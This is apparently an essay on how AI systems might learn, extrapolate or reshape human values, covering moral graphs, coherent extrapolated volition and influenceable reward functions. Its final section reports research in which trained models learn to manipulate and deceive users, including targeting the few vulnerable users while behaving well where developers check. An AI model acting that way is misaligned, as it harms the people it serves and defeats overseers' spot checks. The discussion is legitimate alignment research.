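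Three values from the homework question illustrate this: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. In one story, the narrator used to rely on routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy showed her how much more curiosity could do. Participants agreed that she had become wiser about motivation, since discipline and curiosity both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity gets there more effectively. The graph therefore has an arrow from discipline to curiosity. It has none between curiosity and family life, because moving from one to the other would mean deciding that a different thing matters.

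To find the leading values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores higher if an arrow reaches it from a value that itself scores well:

score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × sum of [score(*u*) / arrows leaving *u*]

The sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, *N* is the number of values, and *d* is usually 0.85. Suppose participants also judged a third value, letting the boy choose his own projects, to be wiser than curiosity. With only these three values in the graph, discipline scores 0.05, curiosity 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0925, and own projects 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.0925, or about 0.129. Curiosity and own projects each have one arrow pointing to them, but own projects ranks first because its arrow comes from curiosity, which participants judged wiser than discipline.

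The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle of arrows leading back to where they started. Participants saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others judged wiser and one they judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, although the evidence comes from only one value on one question.

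Calling one value wiser than another presupposes that a person's values can improve. If Helen's good were whatever she actually wants, giving up status for friendship would change her values without improving them. Klingefjord and colleagues define a new value as wiser for a person if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the old one. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against other things that matter. She judges the new value by concerns she already had, much as the rabbi's daughter judges the Sabbath by other things she cares about. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say what ultimately makes a value correct.

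This works for Helen if she pursued status because she wanted to matter to people. Friendship may be a better way to do that, and the graph can record the improvement. But if she valued rank for its own sake, her move to friendship is what Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus, and the graph has no arrow for it. The method can record that someone has found a better way to honour what she cared about, but not that she cared about the wrong thing.

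### Thick models of value

The three researchers behind the moral graph also contributed to a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its owner intends and still harm people, if the owner's goals conflict with what people value. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but a recommender system measures this as engagement, a company as daily active users, and investors as quarterly revenue. Full-stack alignment means bringing the AI system and the institutions around it into line with people's values at the same time. This requires descriptions of values that keep their meaning as they pass from one institution to the next.

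In their view, neither a ranking of preferences nor a written instruction does this. If an assistant is told to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support or correct one another. They compare such a model to a grammar, which determines how people can form sentences but lets them decide what to say.

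The moral graph follows this approach by admitting only criteria that people see as part of living well and by recording when one value improves on another. Sometimes the improvement reconciles two conflicting values. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should take priority. Edelman and colleagues also suggest tying norms to what a community practises, or checking whether a value such as honesty remains useful from many people's standpoints. They imagine an assistant that learns a user wants to live healthily and asks what she cares about before making any plans. She might care more about enjoying being active than about getting better test results.

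Recording the reasons for a value helps if values are fallible. If the assistant knows that Maya wants to sleep because she is tired in lectures, the two of them can reconsider once term ends. But someone still has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of a merely instrumental aim that a system should leave out. At forty, Helen thought rank was part of a good life, although her devotion to it might seem instrumental too. If the system excludes that devotion, the designers have settled the question she was getting wrong, but if the system includes it, the richer model has not detected her mistake. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and the moral graph study did not include training an AI system on the graph.

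### Finding values or making them

Reflection may also create the values it seems to uncover. When psychologists ask people to choose between two bets, many pick the one that is more likely to win. When asked what each bet is worth, many of the same people put a higher price on the other one, which has a bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* collects research on such reversals. An earlier article by Slovic, also titled *The construction of preference*, describes the view this research led to, that people's preferences are "often constructed--not merely revealed" when someone asks about them.

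Blair and colleagues have come to accept this about their own system. In 2024 they called the stage at which users reconsider their first judgments the "preference clarification loop", and in 2025 they renamed it the "preference construction loop". The conversation can correct a user's earlier description of a value only if she already had that value, because otherwise there was nothing for the description to get wrong. A newly constructed value may still be worth acting on. Someone who has never thought about whether respect includes clearing up a neighbour's garbage can form a sensible view of her own in five minutes. But if an equally fair conversation would have led her to the opposite view, the system would be learning about the conversation rather than about her values.

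How often this happens is unknown, but in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much people's answers vary without guided reflection. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in ten sessions over two weeks, hiding the repetition by reordering the patients and their details. Answers split almost evenly on one hard case, in which one patient would gain twenty years of life and the other would gain ten but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

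The second of their two studies recruited 82 people. When a case was repeated, participants gave their more common answer at least 99 percent of the time if the case was easy, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time if it was controversial. Someone answering at random would score at least 50 percent on this measure, so participants were less consistent than they might appear from these figures. They were also less consistent when they found a choice difficult. But they typically spent six or seven seconds on each controversial case, so the study doesn't show that careful reflection is equally unstable.

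Repeating the reflective interview a few weeks later would test whether people's answers are stable, but neither Blair and colleagues nor Klingefjord and colleagues did this. Since people may remember what they said the first time, a comparison group should answer the same questions twice without reflecting. If the answers of those who reflected changed less than the comparison group's, that would support the method. A changed answer wouldn't by itself show that the first interview had constructed a value, because people sometimes learn. But if many participants reversed their views within a fortnight and couldn't name anything they had learned, it would be hard to believe that either interview had found what they value.

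### What the interviewer adds

A repeated interview could also give the same result twice because the interviewer pushes people the same way each time. An agreeable interviewer would have helped Helen little at forty, since it would have turned her ambition into an attractive card about professional excellence. A persuasive one might have talked her into valuing friendship or embroidery. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it is hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted, but they don't measure the effect.

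The evidence from the other studies is indirect. Blair and colleagues identify five of the 21 participants in the respect study who rethought or refined their definitions in response to the system's suggestions, and one who was unmoved. This shows that the suggestions influenced some people's definitions, but not whether they improved them. A simple test would be to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants about garbage and the other half about stolen apples. If each group then treated the consideration it had heard about as essential to respect, the system would be teaching people its own definition.

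In the moral graph study, GPT-4 often showed people an existing card that it classified as equivalent to theirs, and 95 percent felt that the card they ended up sharing with others represented them well. GPT-4 may have matched the cards well, or people may accept almost any kindly worded description of themselves. Their satisfaction can't show which explanation is right, just as Helen's gratitude couldn't show that her guardian was right. Occasionally substituting a card from someone with quite different values, without telling participants, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

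The stories make the same worry stronger, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could ask GPT-4 for a story in the opposite direction, about someone who followed her curiosity everywhere, finished nothing and came to value discipline. If readers thought she had become wiser too, the arrow would reflect the quality of the storytelling. The near absence of cycles in the graph is reassuring only if participants often saw stories in both directions.

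Repeating the interview with a different interviewer would test all of this at once. The same person could talk to models from two companies, or to a model and then a human, and independent judges could compare the resulting cards without knowing which interviewer produced them. Influence during everyday use of an assistant is harder to detect because there is no second interview for comparison.

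### Values that are hard to put into words

All these methods ask people to explain themselves in writing, which some people do much better than others. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argued that direct, emotionally neutral questions are a poor way to elicit some ethical values, and suggested more indirect methods that use stories and feeling. GPT-4 partly does this when it asks about personal history and admired people. These questions may help someone who cares deeply about a piece of land but has no theory of why it matters.

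The studies provide little evidence about who benefits most. Blair and colleagues recruited everyone from one university, and even there a participant said that "vibes" had decided three or four of the hardest car dilemmas. The study in which 97 percent of American participants arrived at a values card had a more representative sample, but GPT-4 wrote the cards, and a card can be fluent even when it is based on a poor understanding of the person. Researchers could compare how well the cards or transcripts predict later choices across levels of education, and between people who write a lot and people who write little.

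If the predictions turned out worse for people who write little, a system could let them show what they value by judging examples. In the car dilemmas, thirty quick judgments predicted people's answers better than a long conversation did. But this would bring back part of the problem that reflection was supposed to solve, because a person can judge thirty examples consistently without asking whether her rule is good. Helen at forty, who would probably have been too busy for the interview, would have judged every client dinner worth attending.

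## Extrapolating values beyond what people now accept

A system that knew Helen well enough could predict what she would say after an interview, or after ten years of thinking about how to live, and act on that prediction without interviewing her. Researchers call this extrapolation. The informed-desire theorists also appealed to what people would want if they knew more, but they were defining a person's good and did not need to work out the answer for anyone in particular. A system that extrapolates has to produce an answer for a particular person, who may never have considered it or may reject it.

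### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted a goal for a superintelligence, an AI system so far beyond human ability that it could reshape the world. He did not trust programmers to write down the right moral principles, since they might discover their mistake too late. So he proposed that the system should work out what humankind would want under better conditions.

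Most of Yudkowsky's examples are about a man called Fred. In one, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone, with four hypothetical changes to what people know and what they are like.

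The first change is that they know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. The second is that they think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might find a much simpler way after thinking for another week, without learning any new facts.

The third change makes people more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow out of hating anyone. A system that could read his mind might predict that, with less hatred in him, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This change goes further than the first two because Fred really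 wants two conflicting things, and it favours the one he would like to be moved by.

Finally, people in the extrapolation have "grown up farther together". People form their views by living and arguing with one another, so Yudkowsky did not want the system to predict what each person would conclude alone.

CEV was meant only as a starting point. Once the system had a fair idea of what humankind would want, it would check whether people would want their values extrapolated this way. They might instead want a different method, a constitution or a shutdown.

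### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three ways an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best prediction is that you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency. Pettigrew's Cheragh is an example, because she would regret writing her novel but also regret not writing it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance they would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

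The system would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, without much spread or muddle, and few people strongly objected. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humankind might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent, so this isn't majority rule. Where the system couldn't predict what people would come to wish, it would leave the options open and wait for them to decide.

Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we already have.

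Within two days Yudkowsky had changed his mind about including these rules from the start. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, people would find it too hard to escape the programmers' first design. But without the rules, minorities have less protection. He accepted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong.

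*Position* (2026) argues for a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes may not override. A CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception, and the minimum would forbid this. Yudkowsky could object that the minimum is another list drawn up by programmers. *Position* replies that its requirements are means to almost any end, much like Rawls's primary goods. This reply is convincing for accuracy, since nobody can extrapolate wishes without it, but less convincing for honesty, which *Position* admits is not guaranteed to serve every set of aims. A better reason to require honesty is that people need it to find out when an extrapolation has gone wrong.

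In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can give an AI system a complicated goal.

### Christiano's deliberation

Yudkowsky left the method of extrapolation unspecified, and at one point simply called it "something complicated". The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal exactly. His idea was to take a precise simulation of a person's brain, place it in an imaginary environment with enormous computing resources, and let the person think for as long as necessary about what the AI system should aim for. The system's goal is whatever the person finally decides on. In *Indirect decision theory*, on the website Arbital, he gives the core of the definition as a formula for the value of a possible world *w*:

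U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

The system should then choose the action with the highest expected value of U.

Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number has an exact value, and mathematicians can estimate it closely even though nobody could count the primes. Similarly, a system might be confident that the simulated person would not want everyone dead long before it could predict her views on subtler questions.

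In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano suggested a different way to specify the reflection. Suppose someone asks Helen whether she should stay at her firm and gives her a few days to answer. She can use books, computers, conversation and an oracle that immediately tells her what her considered judgment would be on any other question. She might ask it what senior partners' lives are like at sixty, or whether rank matters in itself. Each answer is what she would have said after a few days on that question, with the same oracle to help her. If she asks ten questions, each answer draws on ten more, and each of those on another ten, then her few days of thought rest on 1,110 other inquiries. The definition can fail if the questions depend on one another in a circle, but otherwise it describes far more reflection than anyone could do in a lifetime.

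Both definitions are easier to criticize than CEV because they specify who does the thinking and under what conditions. The simulated person needs to be sensible enough to use her resources well. She might go mad after a long time alone with them, or convince herself of something dreadful. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his 2012 proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

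Language models make a much looser version possible. *Alignment*, an online essay, suggests telling a good enough model to do what a particular person would have wanted, "having considered this carefully for a while". The model then has to decide what counts as careful consideration and how long a while is, which is most of what Christiano was trying to specify.

### The same two books in a different order

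How a person reflects can affect the conclusions she reaches, even if she takes in the same information. Ruth, an invented widow of sixty, can't decide whether to live mostly alone or move in with her sister's large family. She plans to read two books. One is a memoir by a hermit who argues that the longing for company is mostly a longing for approval and passes if you sit still for long enough. The other is a novel about people who say they need nobody and all turn out to have been hurt.

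If Ruth reads the memoir first, she learns to distrust longing. When the novel then moves her to tears, she takes them as a sign of the craving the hermit described. If she reads the novel first, she learns to distrust people who boast of their independence, and she sees the hermit as a frightened man who writes well.

As a toy calculation, suppose Ruth's attitude runs from −1 (wholly in favour of company) to 1 (wholly in favour of solitude) and starts at 0. A book moves her by 0.6 toward the side it favours if she is undecided or already leans that way, but by only 0.2 if she leans the other way.

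- Memoir, then novel: 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
- Novel, then memoir: 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4

The two Ruths will still disagree after rereading the books in turn, because each keeps giving more weight to the book she agrees with. Each also approves of how she reached her view. Both sets of values are therefore stable, and the question of what Ruth would want after reading both books has no single answer.

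The result depends on her first conclusion changing how she weighs the second book. If each book always moved her by 0.6, she would end at 0 whichever she read first. Most people can name a book that would have meant nothing to them at another age, but nobody knows how often, in real reflection, earlier conclusions change how people weigh what they read later.

Yudkowsky would treat Ruth's case as spread and leave the choice to her. He also accepted that different starting definitions of CEV might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. But Ruth's two selves disagree about what would be a nice place to live. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which advocates AI that helps people flourish, avoids this difficulty by not assuming that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

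### Carlsmith's three problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. But he has raised three problems for it: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Circularity arises because someone has to decide which kinds of reflection count. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will consider its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would call the effect insight. She can't appeal to the truth about value to decide which description is right, because on the view Carlsmith is discussing, the right kind of reflection determines what is valuable for her.

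Her present standards may be a bad basis for choosing a method of reflection, since she may be undecided about them too, or they may be poor ones. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* worries that status games make many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. She also can't let her idealized self choose the method, because she can't identify that self until she has chosen a method. The same circularity would arise if people had to use the best voting system to vote on which system is best. Her eventual approval of the method isn't enough to justify it either. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it gave her that value.

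Christiano replies that a person can improve her judgment in small steps. If she is exhausted, frightened or short of time, she can recognize that she would judge better after some sleep, or once the danger had passed. She can then choose the next improvement from that slightly better position. This breaks the circle, because she starts from judgments she already has and each version of her has to approve only the next step. Christiano admits that the method becomes less useful once she has dealt with the obvious problems, and that even the simple steps involve value judgments. Still, most people who worry about their values are tired, hurried or badly informed in ways they could fix, so the easy steps may improve their judgment considerably.

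Indeterminacy is Ruth's problem on a larger scale. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. Another version, improved in a different order, might want something else just as baffling, even though neither version has missed any information.

A single philosophical argument could also greatly change a person's extrapolated values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that natural selection shaped our values without tracking any truth about what is good. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Some philosophers think evolution undermines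 selfish values this way but not impartial benevolence. If an extrapolated Helen were convinced, she might give up rank and spend her evenings working for strangers instead of seeing her friends. If she found the argument slightly less convincing, she might keep seeing her friends. Dale and Saad don't claim that such arguments succeed, but they think an approach to alignment is incomplete if it can't handle them.

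Tolerating some vagueness, an option Carlsmith takes seriously, is a better reply than hoping that all reasonable ways of reflecting converge. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can conclude that this would be a mistake for him. Ruth's two selves disagree about company but would probably agree that she shouldn't spend her remaining years suing her neighbours. Extrapolation may therefore be more useful for ruling out lives than for choosing among the rest, which supports Yudkowsky's idea of giving more weight to warnings than to recommendations.

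Passivity is the least familiar of the three. Suppose Helen believes that she should do whatever she would choose if fully informed, and then she becomes fully informed. Her belief now implies that she should do whatever she would choose in her current position, but she hasn't chosen yet, so it can't guide her choice. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to make up her mind, and that doing so partly creates her values. He would therefore treat idealized selves as advisers, so someone whose idealized self turned out to be a villain would not have to become one.

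The view can avoid this regress by appealing to what an idealized Helen would desire, because desires can arise without a decision. An objective list theorist avoids it too, because she thinks Helen has something to discover. But both replies allow that reflection sometimes involves deciding, and Ruth might well have to decide between solitude and company even after reading everything. If so, a system that predicts her decision has not left the decision to her, however accurate the prediction.

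### Methods that agree only in ordinary life

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that choices alone can't reveal values, also worries about relying on any one method of learning what people value. He distinguishes methods based on what people choose, what they say, emotions such as regret and joy, and an explicit procedure such as CEV. In everyday life these methods roughly agree. Someone who regrets missing a friend's wedding will usually say so and try not to miss the next one.

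Armstrong compares this to a town with only sunny days and snowstorms. There, a thermometer, a barometer and a glance at the clouds all give the same information, and you could easily forget that they measure different things. In a town that also has rain, they no longer give the same information. A powerful AI system could take people into conditions that nobody has experienced, and we would want it to if, for example, it could end poverty.

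Suppose such a system let people live for three hundred years in good health. Helen's choices might suggest that she wants to practise law for another century. She might say she wants to travel, but feel regret only about her friends. A prediction of what she would want after long reflection might include none of these. Armstrong argues that asking which method is correct doesn't help, because the methods no longer agree and we have no theory of human values that tells us which to follow.

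In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Armstrong called human values "contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined". He thought the first three faults were relatively easy to deal with. The last is harder, because people have never considered most of the situations they might face. If an elected leader starts to behave like an authoritarian, citizens may be unsure whether this is a tyranny to resist or a bad government to vote out. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on how an AI system might sensibly extend a concept to new cases, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

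One reader objected that the simulated people in Christiano's proposal would be trying to work out what human values are, so their conclusions should bear some relation to the truth. Armstrong answered that they might come under social pressure, or alter themselves, before they noticed anything was wrong. Another reader suggested using several methods that fail in different ways, since an average of rough estimates is often more accurate than a single careful one. This seems sensible, and sharp disagreement between the methods would also give the system a reason to stop. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a young system should suspend its work or call a programmer, rather than guess, if people's wishes became too chaotic to extrapolate.

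### When Helen rejects the verdict

Suppose all the other methods give the same answer, but Helen's own opinion differs. When she is forty, a system predicts that after long reflection she would put her friends before her rank. It tells her this, and she calls it nonsense. The system could act on the prediction anyway, explain its reasons and wait, or act only on small changes that she accepts one at a time.

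The system may be wrong about what she would conclude. If an objective list theory is true, her conclusion could also be mistaken, even if the system predicts it correctly.

Acting on the prediction saves Helen years if she is mistaken. But a prediction of what she would endorse does not satisfy Dworkin's endorsement constraint, because she does not endorse it now. If the prediction is wrong, she loses a life she was right to value, and the system may treat her protests as further evidence of her confusion.

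We can use the numbers from the guardian's case to see how much depends on the constraint. Let *p* be the probability that friendship is the better life for her. If it is, friendship is worth 10 and status 4. If it isn't, status is worth 10 and friendship 4. The bonus for endorsement is again 2, and Hurka's weak version again halves the value of what she does not endorse.

| View | System acts | System leaves her alone | Acting is better if |
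|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 + 6*p* | 12 − 6*p* | *p* is above 0.67 |
| Hurka's weak version | 2 + 3*p* | 10 − 6*p* | *p* is above 0.89 |
| Constitutive | 0 | 10 − 6*p* | never |

If a person's endorsement only adds to the value of what is already good for her, a fairly reliable system may overrule her. On the constitutive view, nothing benefits her unless she endorses it, so even a perfect prediction does not justify overruling her unless she later comes to endorse the result and the benefits from then on outweigh what she lost in the meantime.

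**Offering it with reasons and waiting.** If Helen is mistaken, she may lose a great deal during the wait. At a medium distance, she would agree only after years of argument, and her friends may have moved away by then. Some of the reasons may also be impossible to put into words, if Paul is right that people learn what certain lives are like only by living them.

If the prediction is mistaken, Helen can reject it, which may help the system find its error, but the danger is that the system will persuade her instead. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), researchers showed people an AI system's account of their values, which they could accept, revise or reject. The system's predictions correlated moderately with people's own reports (about 0.58), and 63.6 percent were within one point on the rating scale. One participant thought the system might have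 picked up "what I really believe versus what I want", and the researchers saw in this a risk that AI could talk people into views they do not hold. The system was also predicting values that people could report at the time, whereas a forecast of what Helen would think in ten years cannot be checked against her answers today.

Yudkowsky opposed this policy for humankind as a whole. He thought that if a CEV system argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, they would stop inventing their own philosophies and just ask it for the answer. This worry about dependence is fair, but if Helen can't see the reasoning, she has no way to notice that the system has mistaken her shyness at parties for a dislike of her colleagues.

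**Acting only on steps she accepts.** The system might propose that she keep one evening a month free for an old friend, then two if she enjoys it. She learns by experience as well as argument, and nothing happens without her consent. However, if she is mistaken about the value of the friendship, she may stop too early. The first dinner with a friend she has neglected for years will probably be awkward, and she may not see what makes the friendship worth having until after the tenth. She may also accept a step for an unrelated reason, such as that the friend could become a client. She has then agreed to the dinner without endorsing the friendship, so Dworkin's constraint is still not met.

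If the prediction is mistaken, small steps can take her a long way in the wrong direction without her seeing where they lead. If each step has a 5 percent chance of containing an error that she doesn't notice, the chance that twenty steps are all free of such errors is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The system also chooses the order of the steps, which determined the result in Ruth's case. Helen would be safer if the system told her at the outset where it expected the steps to lead, and if she could go back.

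For a person's own life, the best policy seems to combine the last two, with the system explaining its prediction openly and Helen trying out as much of it as she likes. This wastes time if she is wrong, but lets her correct the system if it is wrong. Yudkowsky took much the same view of friends, writing that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he did not extend this to a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway, which he thought was little better than shooting Fred. So there is a case for delaying irreversible requests. If Helen tells her assistant to send her oldest friend a message ending the friendship, it could reasonably ask her to confirm it in the morning.

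Waiting for everyone's agreement is harder when a decision affects everyone. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. His example is a strong objection to requiring everyone's acceptance before anything changes, but it does not justify overruling Helen. Slaveholders were mistaken about what they owed to other people, and abolition could benefit the people they had enslaved whether or not the slaveholders endorsed it. Dworkin's constraint concerns what makes a person's own life better, so it protects Helen's refusal of the dinners but gives a slaveholder no claim over anyone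 else's life.

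## AI systems that change the values they are learning

An assistant that waits for Helen to agree with it can get her agreement by finding something that suits her better or by changing her until she likes what it already offers. If developers reward a system for satisfying people, they reward both methods. Changing people may be the easier one, since common, predictable tastes are easier to satisfy than unusual, demanding ones.

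A system can manipulate people without planning to, because trial and error in training favours any behaviour that earns higher ratings or more clicks. If people give higher ratings once they have stopped worrying about their health, training will strengthen whatever behaviour stopped them worrying.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her diet and her assistant, although she might have been horrified at the start to learn of this outcome.

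### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually model such a system with a Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′. The reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores each step and never changes.

Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), so the same step can be worth a lot to her in one state of mind and nothing in another. Her next state of mind, like the next state of the world, depends on what the system does. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Anyone using it to choose actions must first decide which state of mind to use for the scores.

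In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to ordinary Bob, the totals over ten steps are:

| Preferences used to score each step | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
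|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, the system's total score is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third onward. Recommender systems that plan ahead are scored in nearly this way, because a click records what a person wants at the moment she clicks.

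Scoring by Bob's final preferences is worse. Even a system that looks only one step ahead will convert him, since the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded her.

Bob's initial preferences protect him here only because they were sensible. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by his initial preferences would be to keep him one, and to convert him back if he lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximizes reward by his initial standards may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

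A system that follows a person's initial preferences can even change him in a way he will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The system follows his ambition and keeps urging him to write, although his experience as a poet is worth −10 to him at every step.

### Why the scores are not enough

Limiting how far ahead a system plans may help prevent manipulation, because influence often lowers the score at first and raises it only later. If the converted Bob valued conspiracy theories at only 1 instead of 100, the system would still gain from converting him, but only if it planned at least 102 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible states of mind, where the change is irreversible. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could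 ever be without it, a system that scores by her preferences at each moment and plans far enough ahead will change her.

Planning only a very short way ahead has the opposite problem. A headline that promises more than the article delivers gets a click but later makes the reader trust the site a little less. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will still choose that headline, which is one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

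Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring. One uses the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. Another uses a single set of preferences that the designers consider correct, as coherent extrapolated volition does. The most cautious lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. An assistant that reminded Alice of her mother's birthday would probably pass this test. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and the test would also rule out many changes that people are later glad of.

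They find a flaw in all eight, though this doesn't prove that every possible method is flawed. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with cello lessons, which a child hates at first and loves later, the scores could be the same as Bob's, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. A method that uses only the scores must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. To do better, it needs information about whether the change is an improvement.

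The theory shows only that manipulation can be rewarded. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to manipulate users. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, in settings that resembled ordinary uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real people. But a developer who checks a random sample of conversations could easily miss this targeting.

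### Approval from the person she becomes

If every way of scoring is flawed, designers could instead limit how a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people value, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with the tools around them. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that meet several conditions.

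One condition, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, as she ends up, still supports the path that led there. Let τ be everything that happens up to time T, and let θ_T be her preferences at that time. Then D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is with the path when she looks back, and the condition is:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Her dissatisfaction is high if she thinks some readily available change to the path would have been better. The designers choose ε, the amount of dissatisfaction they will tolerate. The condition allows the cello lessons if the child grows up to be glad of them, and rules out a feed that people enjoy every evening but regret at the end of the year.

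But the condition also allows Bob's conversion, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes has no regrets. If a guardian wore Helen down until she lived for embroidery, she too would approve of how she got there. The condition may even encourage manipulation, since a system can reduce her dissatisfaction either by treating her better or by making her easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require a person's support over a longer period. That would give some weight to Bob's early objections, but also to the child's.

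Their other conditions close some of these gaps. Epistemic integrity requires that the factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow over time. This probably protects Bob, because his new tastes depend on false beliefs. It gives Helen little protection, because wearing her down doesn't require telling her anything false, and they deliberately exclude moral disagreement from the condition.

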